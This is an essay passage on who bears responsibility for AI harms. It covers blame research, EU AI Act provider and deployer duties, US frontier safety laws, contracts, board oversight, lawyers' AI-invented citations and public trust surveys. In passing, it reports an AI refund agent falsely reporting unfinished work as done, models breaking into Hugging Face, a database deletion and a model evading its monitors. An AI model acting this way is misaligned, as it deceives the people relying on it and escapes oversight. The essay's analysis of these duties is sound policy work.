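In 2021 Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha published two experiments about bail decisions in which an AI system either advised or decided. Participants blamed the AI about as much as a human who did the same job, and they expected both to justify their decisions. However, they assigned humans more of the forward-looking kinds of responsibility, such as a duty to make sure that things go well.

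In three experiments published in 2024, Minjoo Joo found that people blame an AI system more when they see it as having more of a mind. This suggests that "went rogue" could work as an excuse, since the phrase implies that the system had intentions. Whether the company benefits seems to depend on how the question is asked. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed the company less when they had to rank the parties by blame, but not when they rated each party separately.

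Tibebu and Shemtaga cite newer work by Noh, who found that ordinary people spread responsibility across the humans and machines involved, and often treat AI as a moral agent while denying that it is conscious. All these studies measure what people say about other people's disasters, usually invented ones, and a customer waiting for her own refund may be less detached. Still, Joo's result suggests a simple precaution. If the board asks "whose fault was it, the clerk's or the agent's?", it invites people to excuse one party because another did worse. It would learn more by asking separately what the clerk, the head of IT, the managers and the developer could each have done.

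## Who is given which duties before anything goes wrong

Legislators, contract lawyers, boards and professional bodies all assign duties before anything goes wrong. A duty is likely to prevent harm only if whoever holds it can find out about the danger and act on it. For example, the retailer could have given its clerk a duty to protect the customer database, but she didn't know about the agent's password and couldn't have changed it.

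### Providers and deployers in the EU

In the case of the hiring tool that wrongly rejects 5,000 qualified applicants, the AI Act treats the software company that sells it as the provider and the employers that buy it as deployers. Both will have duties once the postponed high-risk rules apply to hiring tools in December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act marked up with July's amendments, gives the current wording.

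The software company has to test the tool's accuracy, state the result in the instructions, and describe any foreseeable circumstances in which the tool could endanger people's health, safety or rights. It must build the tool so that a person can overrule or stop it, and keep the technical documentation for ten years. It must also record in writing which managers and staff are responsible for each part of the work. If the shoe retailer had tried to write such a record, it would have noticed that nobody had the job of checking the database.

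Each employer must follow the instructions, watch how the tool performs and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and tell the provider and the regulator.

This works for faults that an employer can detect from its own results, but discrimination is often too hard to detect that way. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of younger applicants and 15% of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 100 applicants in each group would expect to see 20 and 15 people shortlisted. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in three even if the tool treated both groups alike. The provider could find out whether the tool discriminates by pooling results from hundreds of employers,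 if they shared them. The Act makes this possible by requiring providers to monitor their systems after sale and deployers to pass on relevant information. But a provider that would prefer not to find discrimination still has some freedom over how thoroughly it checks.

Some deployers must assess the effect on people's rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do this assessment, but it must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's part in the decision. Applicants get more from these duties than they did from the risk register, but one applicant's explanation won't show how the tool treated everyone else.

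A deployer can also become a provider without noticing. Suppose a restaurant owner pastes 60 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it whom to interview. She probably takes on a provider's duties, including the ten years of documentation, because she is putting an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use. The chatbot's original provider must then give her technical documents, a list of known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it can do with one sentence in its terms. That exception is fair to a company that warned her, but it leaves all the duties with someone who can't test a language model. The rule, which she has probably never heard of, therefore amounts to a ban for her.

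The maximum fine for breaking most of these rules is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small companies.

The refund agent is in the lowest tier, so almost none of this applies to it. A duty on the model's developer might still have helped the retailer. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give the companies that build on them enough documentation to understand each model's capabilities and limitations. A tendency to report unfinished work as finished seems to belong in that documentation. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission, which gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

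### Three American laws for the largest developers

American state legislators have written safety laws aimed at the most capable models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place their heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. They must also not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

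| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

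Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that reporting times differ widely. All three states require a faster warning, within 24 hours, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Developers have more of the relevant information and power than anyone else in the chain, because they know what their own tests found and can delay a release. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* asks them to look for catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The refund agent, the hiring tool and the PocketOS deletion all fall far below that threshold.

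An alarming event can fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, but OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July. A duty to report that break-in would probably have depended on the part of the definition about deceiving the developer, and lawyers could still be disputing whether that part applied after the 72-hour reporting deadline had passed.

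The developer also writes the standard that the state holds it to. It breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the framework's promises modest. Legislators anticipated some of this and required the framework to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds and cybersecurity. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish its reasons within 30 days. But none of the three laws sets the danger thresholds.

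Illinois has gone furthest in checking whether developers keep their promises. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the other two states have no equivalent to Illinois's audit, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the law as a move from self-reporting to verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no notes. The public gets a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

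These are good rules, but they only partly answer Weil's objection to verifiers, because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor's main job is also fairly narrow. It has to determine whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the law's requirements. A developer that set its danger threshold far too high could pass the audit if it stuck to that threshold.

The fines are small. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer the law covers, and about 0.004% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. The EU's ceiling would be more than five times as high even for that developer. Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, and New York's law expressly leaves a developer free to argue that someone else is responsible for the harm. Injured people keep any claims they have under other laws.

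The provisions about staff may be the most useful. Under the Illinois law, a developer may not punish employees who work on safety for telling the state about a serious danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. An engineer who sees a model evading its monitors but cannot stop a release can use the channel to inform people who can.

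These duties could all change. A draft federal bill from June would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

### What a contract moves

Most businesses will encounter AI duties in a contract long before they do in a statute. Besides indemnities and liability caps, the most important clauses are warranties, in which a seller promises how its product will perform, and usage policies, which list what the customer may not do.

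Suppose the retailer had built its refund agent on one of Anthropic's models, under the standard commercial terms that took effect in June 2025.

| Clause | What it provides | Effect in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The customer decides whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them | Checking the closing message was the retailer's job |
| Warranty | The service comes "as is" | Anthropic broke no promise when the agent misreported |
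| Usage policy | The customer must avoid forbidden uses and take precautions in some sensitive ones | None; an honest refund tool is allowed |
| Anthropic's indemnity | Anthropic covers claims that paid use of the service infringes intellectual property | None; nobody is suing over copyright |
| Customer's indemnity | The customer covers claims over the data it supplies or over forbidden uses | The retailer might have to pay Anthropic's costs if somebody sued Anthropic over the retailer's data |
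| Liability limits | No recovery for indirect losses such as lost revenue or data; a cap of twelve months' fees on the rest | At most £24,000, as under OpenAI's terms, and possibly nothing |

There is a reasonable case for sending most of the risk downstream like this. The retailer's expected loss was £60,000 a year. If the developer had to bear that loss, it would need to charge at least £84,000 a year for the model instead of £24,000, and careful shops would pay the same higher price as careless ones. The retailer also chose the password, so making it pay for the deletion puts the cost on the party that could most easily have prevented the deletion.

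The false report is different because only the developer can train a model to report its work honestly, and it has seen the model run in far more settings than any shop has. The retailer can compare the message with the database, but it can't repair the model. Under these terms, the developer has little financial reason to fix the underlying fault beyond the fear of losing customers. A bank that spends millions might negotiate a higher cap, but a shoe shop accepts the standard terms.

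A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. The woman with the heated slippers could still sue the developer in tort. The contract's terms would matter only afterwards, when the developer and the retailer argued over who should reimburse whom.

Usage policies are closer to prevention, because a developer can cut off a customer that breaks them. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review some kinds of output, such as legal advice, before it reaches a consumer. But the developer sees only the text that passes through its model, so it can't tell whether a lawyer read the advice or someone approved it without reading it.

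Contracts can transfer information as well as money, and the information is usually more useful for preventing harm. The AI Act requires a company that sells a high-risk system to agree in writing with its model supplier on the information and technical access the supplier will provide. The hiring-software company could use this agreement to get test results by age group, provided it asks for them before signing.

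### What directors have to do

The duty that worries directors most is the duty of oversight under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated. Shareholders enforce it through a **Caremark claim**, named after *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company whose employees had made illegal payments to doctors. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders can win by showing either that the directors utterly failed to set up any system for bringing problems to their attention, or that they had such a system and consciously ignored it. Both routes require proof of bad faith, so directors who tried to oversee the company but did it badly are not liable on such a claim.

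Courts used to dismiss most such claims at the outset. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board had not heard about them. The board had no food safety committee, received no regular reports on the subject and set aside no regular time to discuss it. The court called food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which made only food. Two years later, a judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case, and the victims' families had to bring their own lawsuits.

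The company that sells hiring and payroll software has two obvious subjects to worry about. Its directors could handle them in several ways:

- If the minutes never mention whether the payroll software works, the board has Blue Bell's problem.
- If the directors read two reports that the hiring tool unlawfully screens out older applicants, and move to the next item both times, they have ignored a warning they understood.
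- If they get a report every quarter, ask sensible questions and then spend too little on testing, they have probably done their duty, even if the payroll fails at every client at once.

The Delaware courts also distinguish breaking the law from taking a bad business risk. In 2009 a judge dismissed most of a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about the mortgage market, because judging business risk is the directors' job. State AI laws therefore matter more than the size of their fines suggests. Before SB 53, a board that let managers skip a dangerous-capability test had made a questionable business decision. Now, if the company's published framework promises that test, skipping it breaks the law, and a board that knows and does nothing is much more exposed to liability.

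Directors can prevent harm by dismissing the chief executive or stopping a product, but they lack information because they mostly learn what managers choose to tell them. At the largest developers, the whistleblower reports required by Illinois could give directors more information and make it hard for those who receive them to claim later that they weren't told.

For everyone else, the Caremark duty depends more on whether a board has an oversight system than on how good that system is. A board could satisfy most judges with a quarterly slide that rates AI risk amber. This would be better than the Blue Bell board's failure to discuss risk at all, but it would not have uncovered the password.

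### Who oversees AI in practice

Many companies have created the post of chief AI officer, or CAIO, between the board and the people who run the systems. IBM reported in 2025 that 26% of the organisations it surveyed had one, up from 11% two years earlier. US federal agencies must also have one, and the government's 2025 instructions ask these officers both to promote the use of AI and to manage its risks. Combining the two jobs is reasonable because they need much of the same knowledge, but an officer whose bonus depends on how many departments adopt AI will find it harder to tell a department to stop using it.

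In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, though usually only for their own areas. A chief AI officer who learned that her company's hiring tool was discriminating would therefore have to deal with it or report it upwards. If she had no right to see test results or delay a launch, she would have little means of carrying out this duty.

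In a global survey published by the consultancy McKinsey in March 2025, 28% of respondents whose organisations used AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing its governance, and 17% said the board was. On average, they named two leaders. Sharing the job may be sensible if one leader handles the law and the other the technology, but it can also mean that each assumes the other has checked security. The survey doesn't show which is happening, and it relies on what one person at each company believed.

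Another question in the same survey is closer to the refund case. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed all of its output before use, and about as many said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. At companies in the second group, a chief executive may genuinely oversee AI governance while most of what the AI produces is used without review.

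EY, an accounting firm, reviewed what Fortune 100 companies told their shareholders in 2025 and found that 40% had made at least one board committee responsible for overseeing AI, up from 11% the year before. The increase probably reflects both new work and new wording in old committee charters.

### Lawyers and invented citations

The legal profession has settled who is responsible for AI's mistakes more firmly than almost anyone else, by holding the lawyer who signs a document responsible for everything in it.

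In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and accepted its answer that they were. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, explains how existing rules apply to lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but courts and state bars enforce the rules it interprets. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become experts. How carefully they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. They need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from what people enter, and a standard paragraph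 in the engagement letter isn't enough. Senior lawyers have to set policies and supervise the people who work for them. Lawyers who charge by the hour can't bill for the hours that AI saved.

Here it is fair to make the last human user, the lawyer, answer for the output, because she has both the information and the power. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes five minutes to look up, she can check them all in two and a half hours, and nobody can file the brief without her. She is in a much better position than the clerk in the refund case, who might serve only as a moral crumple zone.

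The same arrangement would work badly for the hiring tool. If a recruiter spent ten minutes on each of the 5,000 rejected applicants, she would need about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks, and the employer would have little reason to buy the tool. Even then she would be comparing her judgement with the tool's, whereas a cited case either exists or doesn't. A rule that the last human answers for the output suits work that a person can check quickly against something reliable, but an employer that applies it to other work is mostly choosing whom to blame.

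The rule often fails even in its best case. By November 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions about AI-invented material, many involving people without lawyers. Judges have raised the penalties. In July 2025 an Alabama judge, Anna Manasco, decided that fines were not deterring anyone. She removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. Two of them had not added the invented citations themselves, but their names were on the filings.

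The threat of punishment doesn't help a lawyer who doesn't know she is taking a risk, or who is filing minutes before a deadline. A developer could help by making its product look up each citation before displaying it. The rules for lawyers don't require developers to do this, so the improvement depends on whether law firms will pay for it.

### Promises made at the White House

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates the companies agreed with the president's AI task force in early December.

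By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the safety controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

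The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due, which is a little odd. This may be harmless, since auditors need time to learn how a company works and could point out weak standards while they are still drafts. But each company writes its own minimum standards, and an auditor with nothing else to go on can only report whether the company met them.

Forming a safety team adds little at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have had such teams for years. A team would matter if it could delay a release, but a promise to "monitor" doesn't include that power. The board committee is more promising because directors can order a delay. Combining the auditor's information with the directors' power could work quite well, provided that the auditor reports to the directors and not to the managers whose work it checks.

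A company that missed every deadline would break no law, but one that announced an audit and never held it could face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force. The companies therefore have a reason to be truthful about the accord, and perhaps to say very little about it.

Voluntary promises can take effect sooner than legislation. If the companies meet the timetable, all six will have external auditors a year before Illinois requires its first audit. The accord can't replace that audit, though, because Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if the substitute makes independent audits compulsory. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding regulation. Until it does, the companies can revise or drop their commitments,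 and they are most likely to want to do so when an audit would delay an important release.

### The duties side by side

| Party | Duty | Source | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system, such as the hiring-software company | Test and document the system; build it so that people can overrule it | EU AI Act, from December 2027 for hiring tools | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
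| Deployer of a high-risk system, such as an employer | Follow the instructions; assign competent overseers; suspend a dangerous system; tell the people affected | EU AI Act, from December 2027 for hiring tools | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Large developer | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Up to $1 million; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
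| Large developer | Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois law, from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Business customer, such as the shoe retailer | Check outputs; obey the usage policy | Contract with the developer | Loss of the service; it also bears most losses itself |
| Directors of a Delaware company | Set up a way to hear about serious problems; respond to warnings | Caremark line of cases | Damages owed to the company, if they acted in bad faith |
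| Chief AI officer | Whatever the company assigns; act on warnings in her own area | Job description; Delaware case law | Dismissal; damages in rare cases |
| Lawyer | Verify what she files; protect client information; supervise staff | Professional and court rules | Fines, removal from the case, suspension or disbarment |
| The six accord signatories | Form a safety team; hire an auditor; set minimum standards; aim for a board review | Voluntary pledge | None under the accord; possible action over false claims |

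## Trust: public confidence and whether it is deserved

Few customers read a developer's safety framework or find out whether the developer hired its auditor on time. They choose products on weaker evidence, such as a friend's recommendation or a familiar logo. Companies want these customers' trust and describe losing it as a reputational risk in their filings, but whether a product deserves that trust is a separate question.

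### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting someone means depending on their good will, which leaves you open to betrayal. She thought that relying on something without checking it was not enough to count as trust. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, could tell the time by his daily habits. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were relying on his routine and not on his good will.

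On this view, the clerk only relied on the refund agent, since software has no good will. She may have trusted the people who built it or the managers who told her to use it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that the guidelines behind the EU's AI Act instead assume that people can trust an AI system itself. Talking this way is convenient, but it makes it easy to forget which company people are depending on.

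Trustworthiness makes trust deserved. The philosopher Onora O'Neill breaks it down into competence, honesty and reliability, and argues that we should want well-placed trust, not simply more trust. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. By making itself vulnerable to her, the shop gives her evidence about how it will behave. The shoe retailer's refund policy gave customers the same kind of evidence until its agent left 140 of them without refunds.

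People can trust an unsafe product. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. The company that made it trusted the software, so it had removed the mechanical safeguards used in earlier models. After an accident in Texas, the company's engineers told the hospital that the machine could not have overdosed anyone. The hospital put the machine back into use, and within weeks it overdosed another man, who died.

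People can also distrust a product that works well. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening in which AI supported the radiologists found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening, with few extra false alarms. Yet *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June, found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Respondents generally wanted a person to review the AI's work, as the Swedish radiologists did, so some of those who were uncomfortable might accept screening like Sweden's.

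### Does safety sell?

Companies often give a commercial reason for investing in safety:

1. The company does something about safety that customers can see, such as publishing an audit.
2. Customers trust the product more.
3. More of them use it.
4. Some of them pay, and revenue rises.

Suppose a developer sells an assistant for £100 a year. It spends £400,000 on an independent audit and advertises the result, and 100,000 more people trust the product. If 30,000 of them start using it and 6,000 of them pay, the audit brings in £600,000 in its first year. The developer has become more careful without a court or regulator forcing it to.

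But it would make more money by spending £20,000 on a reassuring badge that persuaded the same 100,000 people. The argument therefore supports only making the product look safe, unless customers can tell an audit from a badge, or find out the difference later and leave.

The best evidence on how people respond to AI comes from Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each person answered questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources or AI in general. The main question was "How willing are you to trust AI", with the particular use named. It covered both relying on AI's output and sharing information with it.

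| | All countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 46% | 39% | 57% |
| Consider AI trustworthy | 58% | 52% | 69% |
| Accept its use at least moderately | 72% | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI regularly | 66% | 58% | 80% |

The 46% includes people who were only "somewhat" willing. More people believed that AI was technically capable (65%) than that it was safe and ethical to use (52%).

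The survey offers some support for the idea that visible safety raises trust. On average, 83% said that safeguards such as monitoring or human oversight would make them more willing to trust an AI system. This is weak evidence, because few people will tell a researcher that safeguards make no difference to them. An independent check by a third party also came last of the eight safeguards, at 74%, which is bad news for the developer that has just paid £400,000 for one. (It's also mildly awkward for KPMG, which sells such checks and helped to fund the study.)

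Gillespie and colleagues then used a statistical model to examine what goes along with trust. Confidence in laws and institutions had by far the strongest link, at 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expecting benefits and only −0.08 for worrying about risks. A company that wanted only trust might therefore gain more by advertising what its product can do than by calming people's fears. The link with confidence in laws and institutions is partly circular, though, because that measure includes confidence that technology companies will use AI in the public interest, which is already close to trusting AI.

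Trust and use had a correlation of 0.48, so differences in trust account for about 23% (0.48²) of the differences in use. Some of this correlation may arise because people who use a tool without mishap tend to start trusting it. Trends over time don't fit the business argument well. In the 17 countries the team also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by 2024, and the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. Over the same period, more employees started using AI at work.

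AI use doesn't always bring in money either. Of the employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 18% paid for a tool themselves.

Two newer Pew reports, both from December 2026, also show Americans' use of AI rising as their confidence in it falls. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, found more people worried that AI is moving too fast. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that this share had risen slightly since 2025, although 57% of the people who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

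### What people say and what they do

If 66% of people use AI regularly and only 46% are willing to trust it, at least 20% must use it without being willing to trust it. This can be consistent, since someone asked about hiring software may distrust it and still use a chatbot to plan a holiday. Others have little choice, because their employer expects them to use AI or a company uses it on them. The 5,000 applicants whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected, for example, could not choose whether to rely on it.

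Stated trust is also a poor guide to how carefully people check AI's output. About 53% of employees in the Melbourne study were willing to trust AI for work. Among those who used it, 66% admitted having relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24% who said they did so only rarely, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. The figures on unchecked work are more useful for preventing accidents than the figure on trust.

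Surveys cannot establish whether trust is deserved. In Nigeria 79% of people were willing to trust AI, and in Finland 25% were. Many of the same chatbots are available in both countries, so a lot of people in at least one country are misjudging them, unless Nigerians and Finns use them for very different things or weigh the risks very differently. The wording of the question also affects the results. Gillespie and colleagues found that healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries, while Yam and colleagues, who asked Americans about comfort, found twice as many uncomfortable as comfortable.

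### The AI Act and acceptable risk

The AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The provider of a high-risk system, such as the hiring tool, must reduce the risks as far as technically feasible and judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU mistakes acceptable risk for trustworthiness.

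Suppose the software company's experts decide that it is acceptable for the tool to wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants. Their decision rests partly on measurement, but they have also weighed applicants' losses against employers' savings, and they work for the company that sells the tool. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), a summary of the argument, says applicants' trust depends on other things, such as the legitimacy of public institutions and trust in the people who design and use the system. Applicants could distrust a tool that passed its assessment, or the official process could lead them to trust it more than it deserves. Laux and colleagues therefore doubt that the Act can engineer citizens' trust, and they accuse the EU of overselling its ambitions. They would give the public a part in decisions about risk.

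A possible defence is that a law can define its own terms. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022), which discusses the draft Act without answering Laux and colleagues directly, says that trustworthiness in EU law means managing risks to health, safety and rights, regardless of personal opinion. Similarly, children's pyjamas can count as flame-resistant by passing a test, whether or not parents trust them. This would be a good answer if the word were used only in the statute, but the EU also uses it to encourage people to adopt AI, and they will understand "trustworthy" in its ordinary sense.

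*Beyond trustworthy AI* observes that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust. This partly excuses the EU for any failure to build trust, but the omission is odd for a law meant to get more people to use AI.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) defends the European Parliament's proposal to judge risk reduction by what is reasonable, over the European Commission's draft rule that providers should reduce risk "as far as possible". The paper concedes that judgements about reasonableness won't make AI more trustworthy unless the people who make them have some legitimacy. It calls this a strong objection, but one that can be overcome. Laux and colleagues would probably agree that legitimacy is needed, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about who has it.

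Public participation can't replace testing. Competence is part of what O'Neill means by trustworthiness, and a panel of citizens can't tell how often a CV sorter makes mistakes. Experts have to measure the 2% error rate, but whether 2% is low enough is the kind of political question that Kaminski warned against treating as technical.

### What Germans would accept from legal AI

For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people in Germany to make this kind of judgement. The survey, carried out in June 2025, used quotas to match the population by age, gender and education. Everyone read a story about a tenant and a landlord who each ask an AI tool about their rights, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge.

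Participants described in their own words the risks and benefits of the legal advice and of the mediation. They then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, and explained why. The average rating was 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation, so people leaned slightly towards accepting both.

The researchers identified 17 kinds of risk and eight kinds of benefit in using AI for legal advice. Errors by the AI were the most common worry for both legal advice and mediation. The lack of a human element, such as empathy, came third for advice and second for mediation. People most valued help with documents and procedures in advice, and saving time in mediation.

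Their explanations show where they were prepared to compromise. The researchers did not count how many people held each view.

| What AI offers | What people feared | When some would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions and less work for courts | It would miss what was particular about a case | In simple disputes, such as this one over rent |
| Legal information for people who can't afford a lawyer | Wrong advice, especially for people who are less skilled with AI | For basic knowledge at an early stage, or after training |
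| Help with drafting and settling disputes | Loss of human judgement | If a person checks the work and a judge decides court cases |
| Neutral decisions | Manipulation by whoever supplies the facts | No clear compromise emerged |

People who considered AI fair were more willing to accept the risks. Knowing more about AI, using it more often or believing that German courts are fair made no significant difference. Together, the factors explained only about 11% of the variation in their willingness, so two people with similar backgrounds could easily disagree.

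The study covers only one country and one fairly low-stakes dispute. Also, 259 of the 858 people who started the survey did not finish it. The survey asked for short essays about tenancy law, and people who dislike that kind of task are probably missing from the results.

EU law puts AI mediation in its high-risk tier and legal advice to citizens in a lower one, yet the average ratings of the two were almost identical. This suggests that the legal categories don't match the distinctions ordinary people make. But the same people rated both uses straight after reading one story, so the result is too weak a basis for redrawing the tiers.

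Kieslich and colleagues conclude that risk assessors should take citizens' concerns into account, because companies mostly assess their own systems and concentrate on technical faults. Their survey doesn't prove that experts overlook these concerns, since it included no experts and many of the same points had already appeared in earlier research, including surveys of judges.

The study makes a better case against leaving the trade-offs to experts. A lawyer can measure how often a chatbot misstates the rules on deposits, but she can't measure how much cheaper advice has to be to make up for those mistakes. The participants, who might have to live with the answer, disagreed about it, and a survey can't settle that disagreement either. Kieslich and colleagues suggest offering AI alongside human legal services instead of replacing them, which lets people choose for themselves. That works well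 for advice, but a tenant can't opt out of receiving the extra letters that her landlord's chatbot writes.

### When a safety claim becomes enforceable

Customers can't inspect a model, so they depend on what its developer tells them. US law holds developers to some of those statements. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and since 1983 the FTC has applied a three-part test for deception. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead, customers are interpreting it reasonably, and it is material, meaning likely to affect what customers do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie or that anyone was hurt.

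Suppose the shoe retailer's website says, "A member of staff checks every refund." This is a factual claim that could affect where people shop, so the retailer needs evidence before publishing it. If no one checks, the claim is deceptive even in a week when the agent pays every refund correctly. The retailer doesn't need evidence for a slogan like "Refunds you'll love", because it makes no factual claim.

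The FTC used this law against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency said the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order, and each breach of that order can cost the company more than $50,000.

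The FTC opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and in October subpoenaed two of the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Investigators can use these records to compare what a company told customers with what it knew. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. These demands gather evidence and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

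Developers can also attract suspicion by sounding worried about safety. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that FTC chair Ferguson accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

States have similar laws, some with larger penalties. Arkansas, one of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, says the company presented ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing about serious risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that the state wants $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 users as a violation, the penalty would be $1 billion. Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, a much broader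 remedy than correcting an advertisement.

### Would companies stop making promises?

If a broken promise can cost a company $1 billion, its lawyers may advise it to promise nothing. How serious this is depends on the promise. Suppose a court would make the developer whose audit brought in £600,000 pay £3 million for a false claim. If the developer did commission the audit, its chance of losing in court might be 1%, an expected cost of £30,000, and it should keep advertising the audit. A competitor that invented its audit might face a 30% chance, an expected cost of £900,000, and would do better to keep quiet. In this case the law discourages only the company that would be lying, which gives customers more reason to believe the developer.

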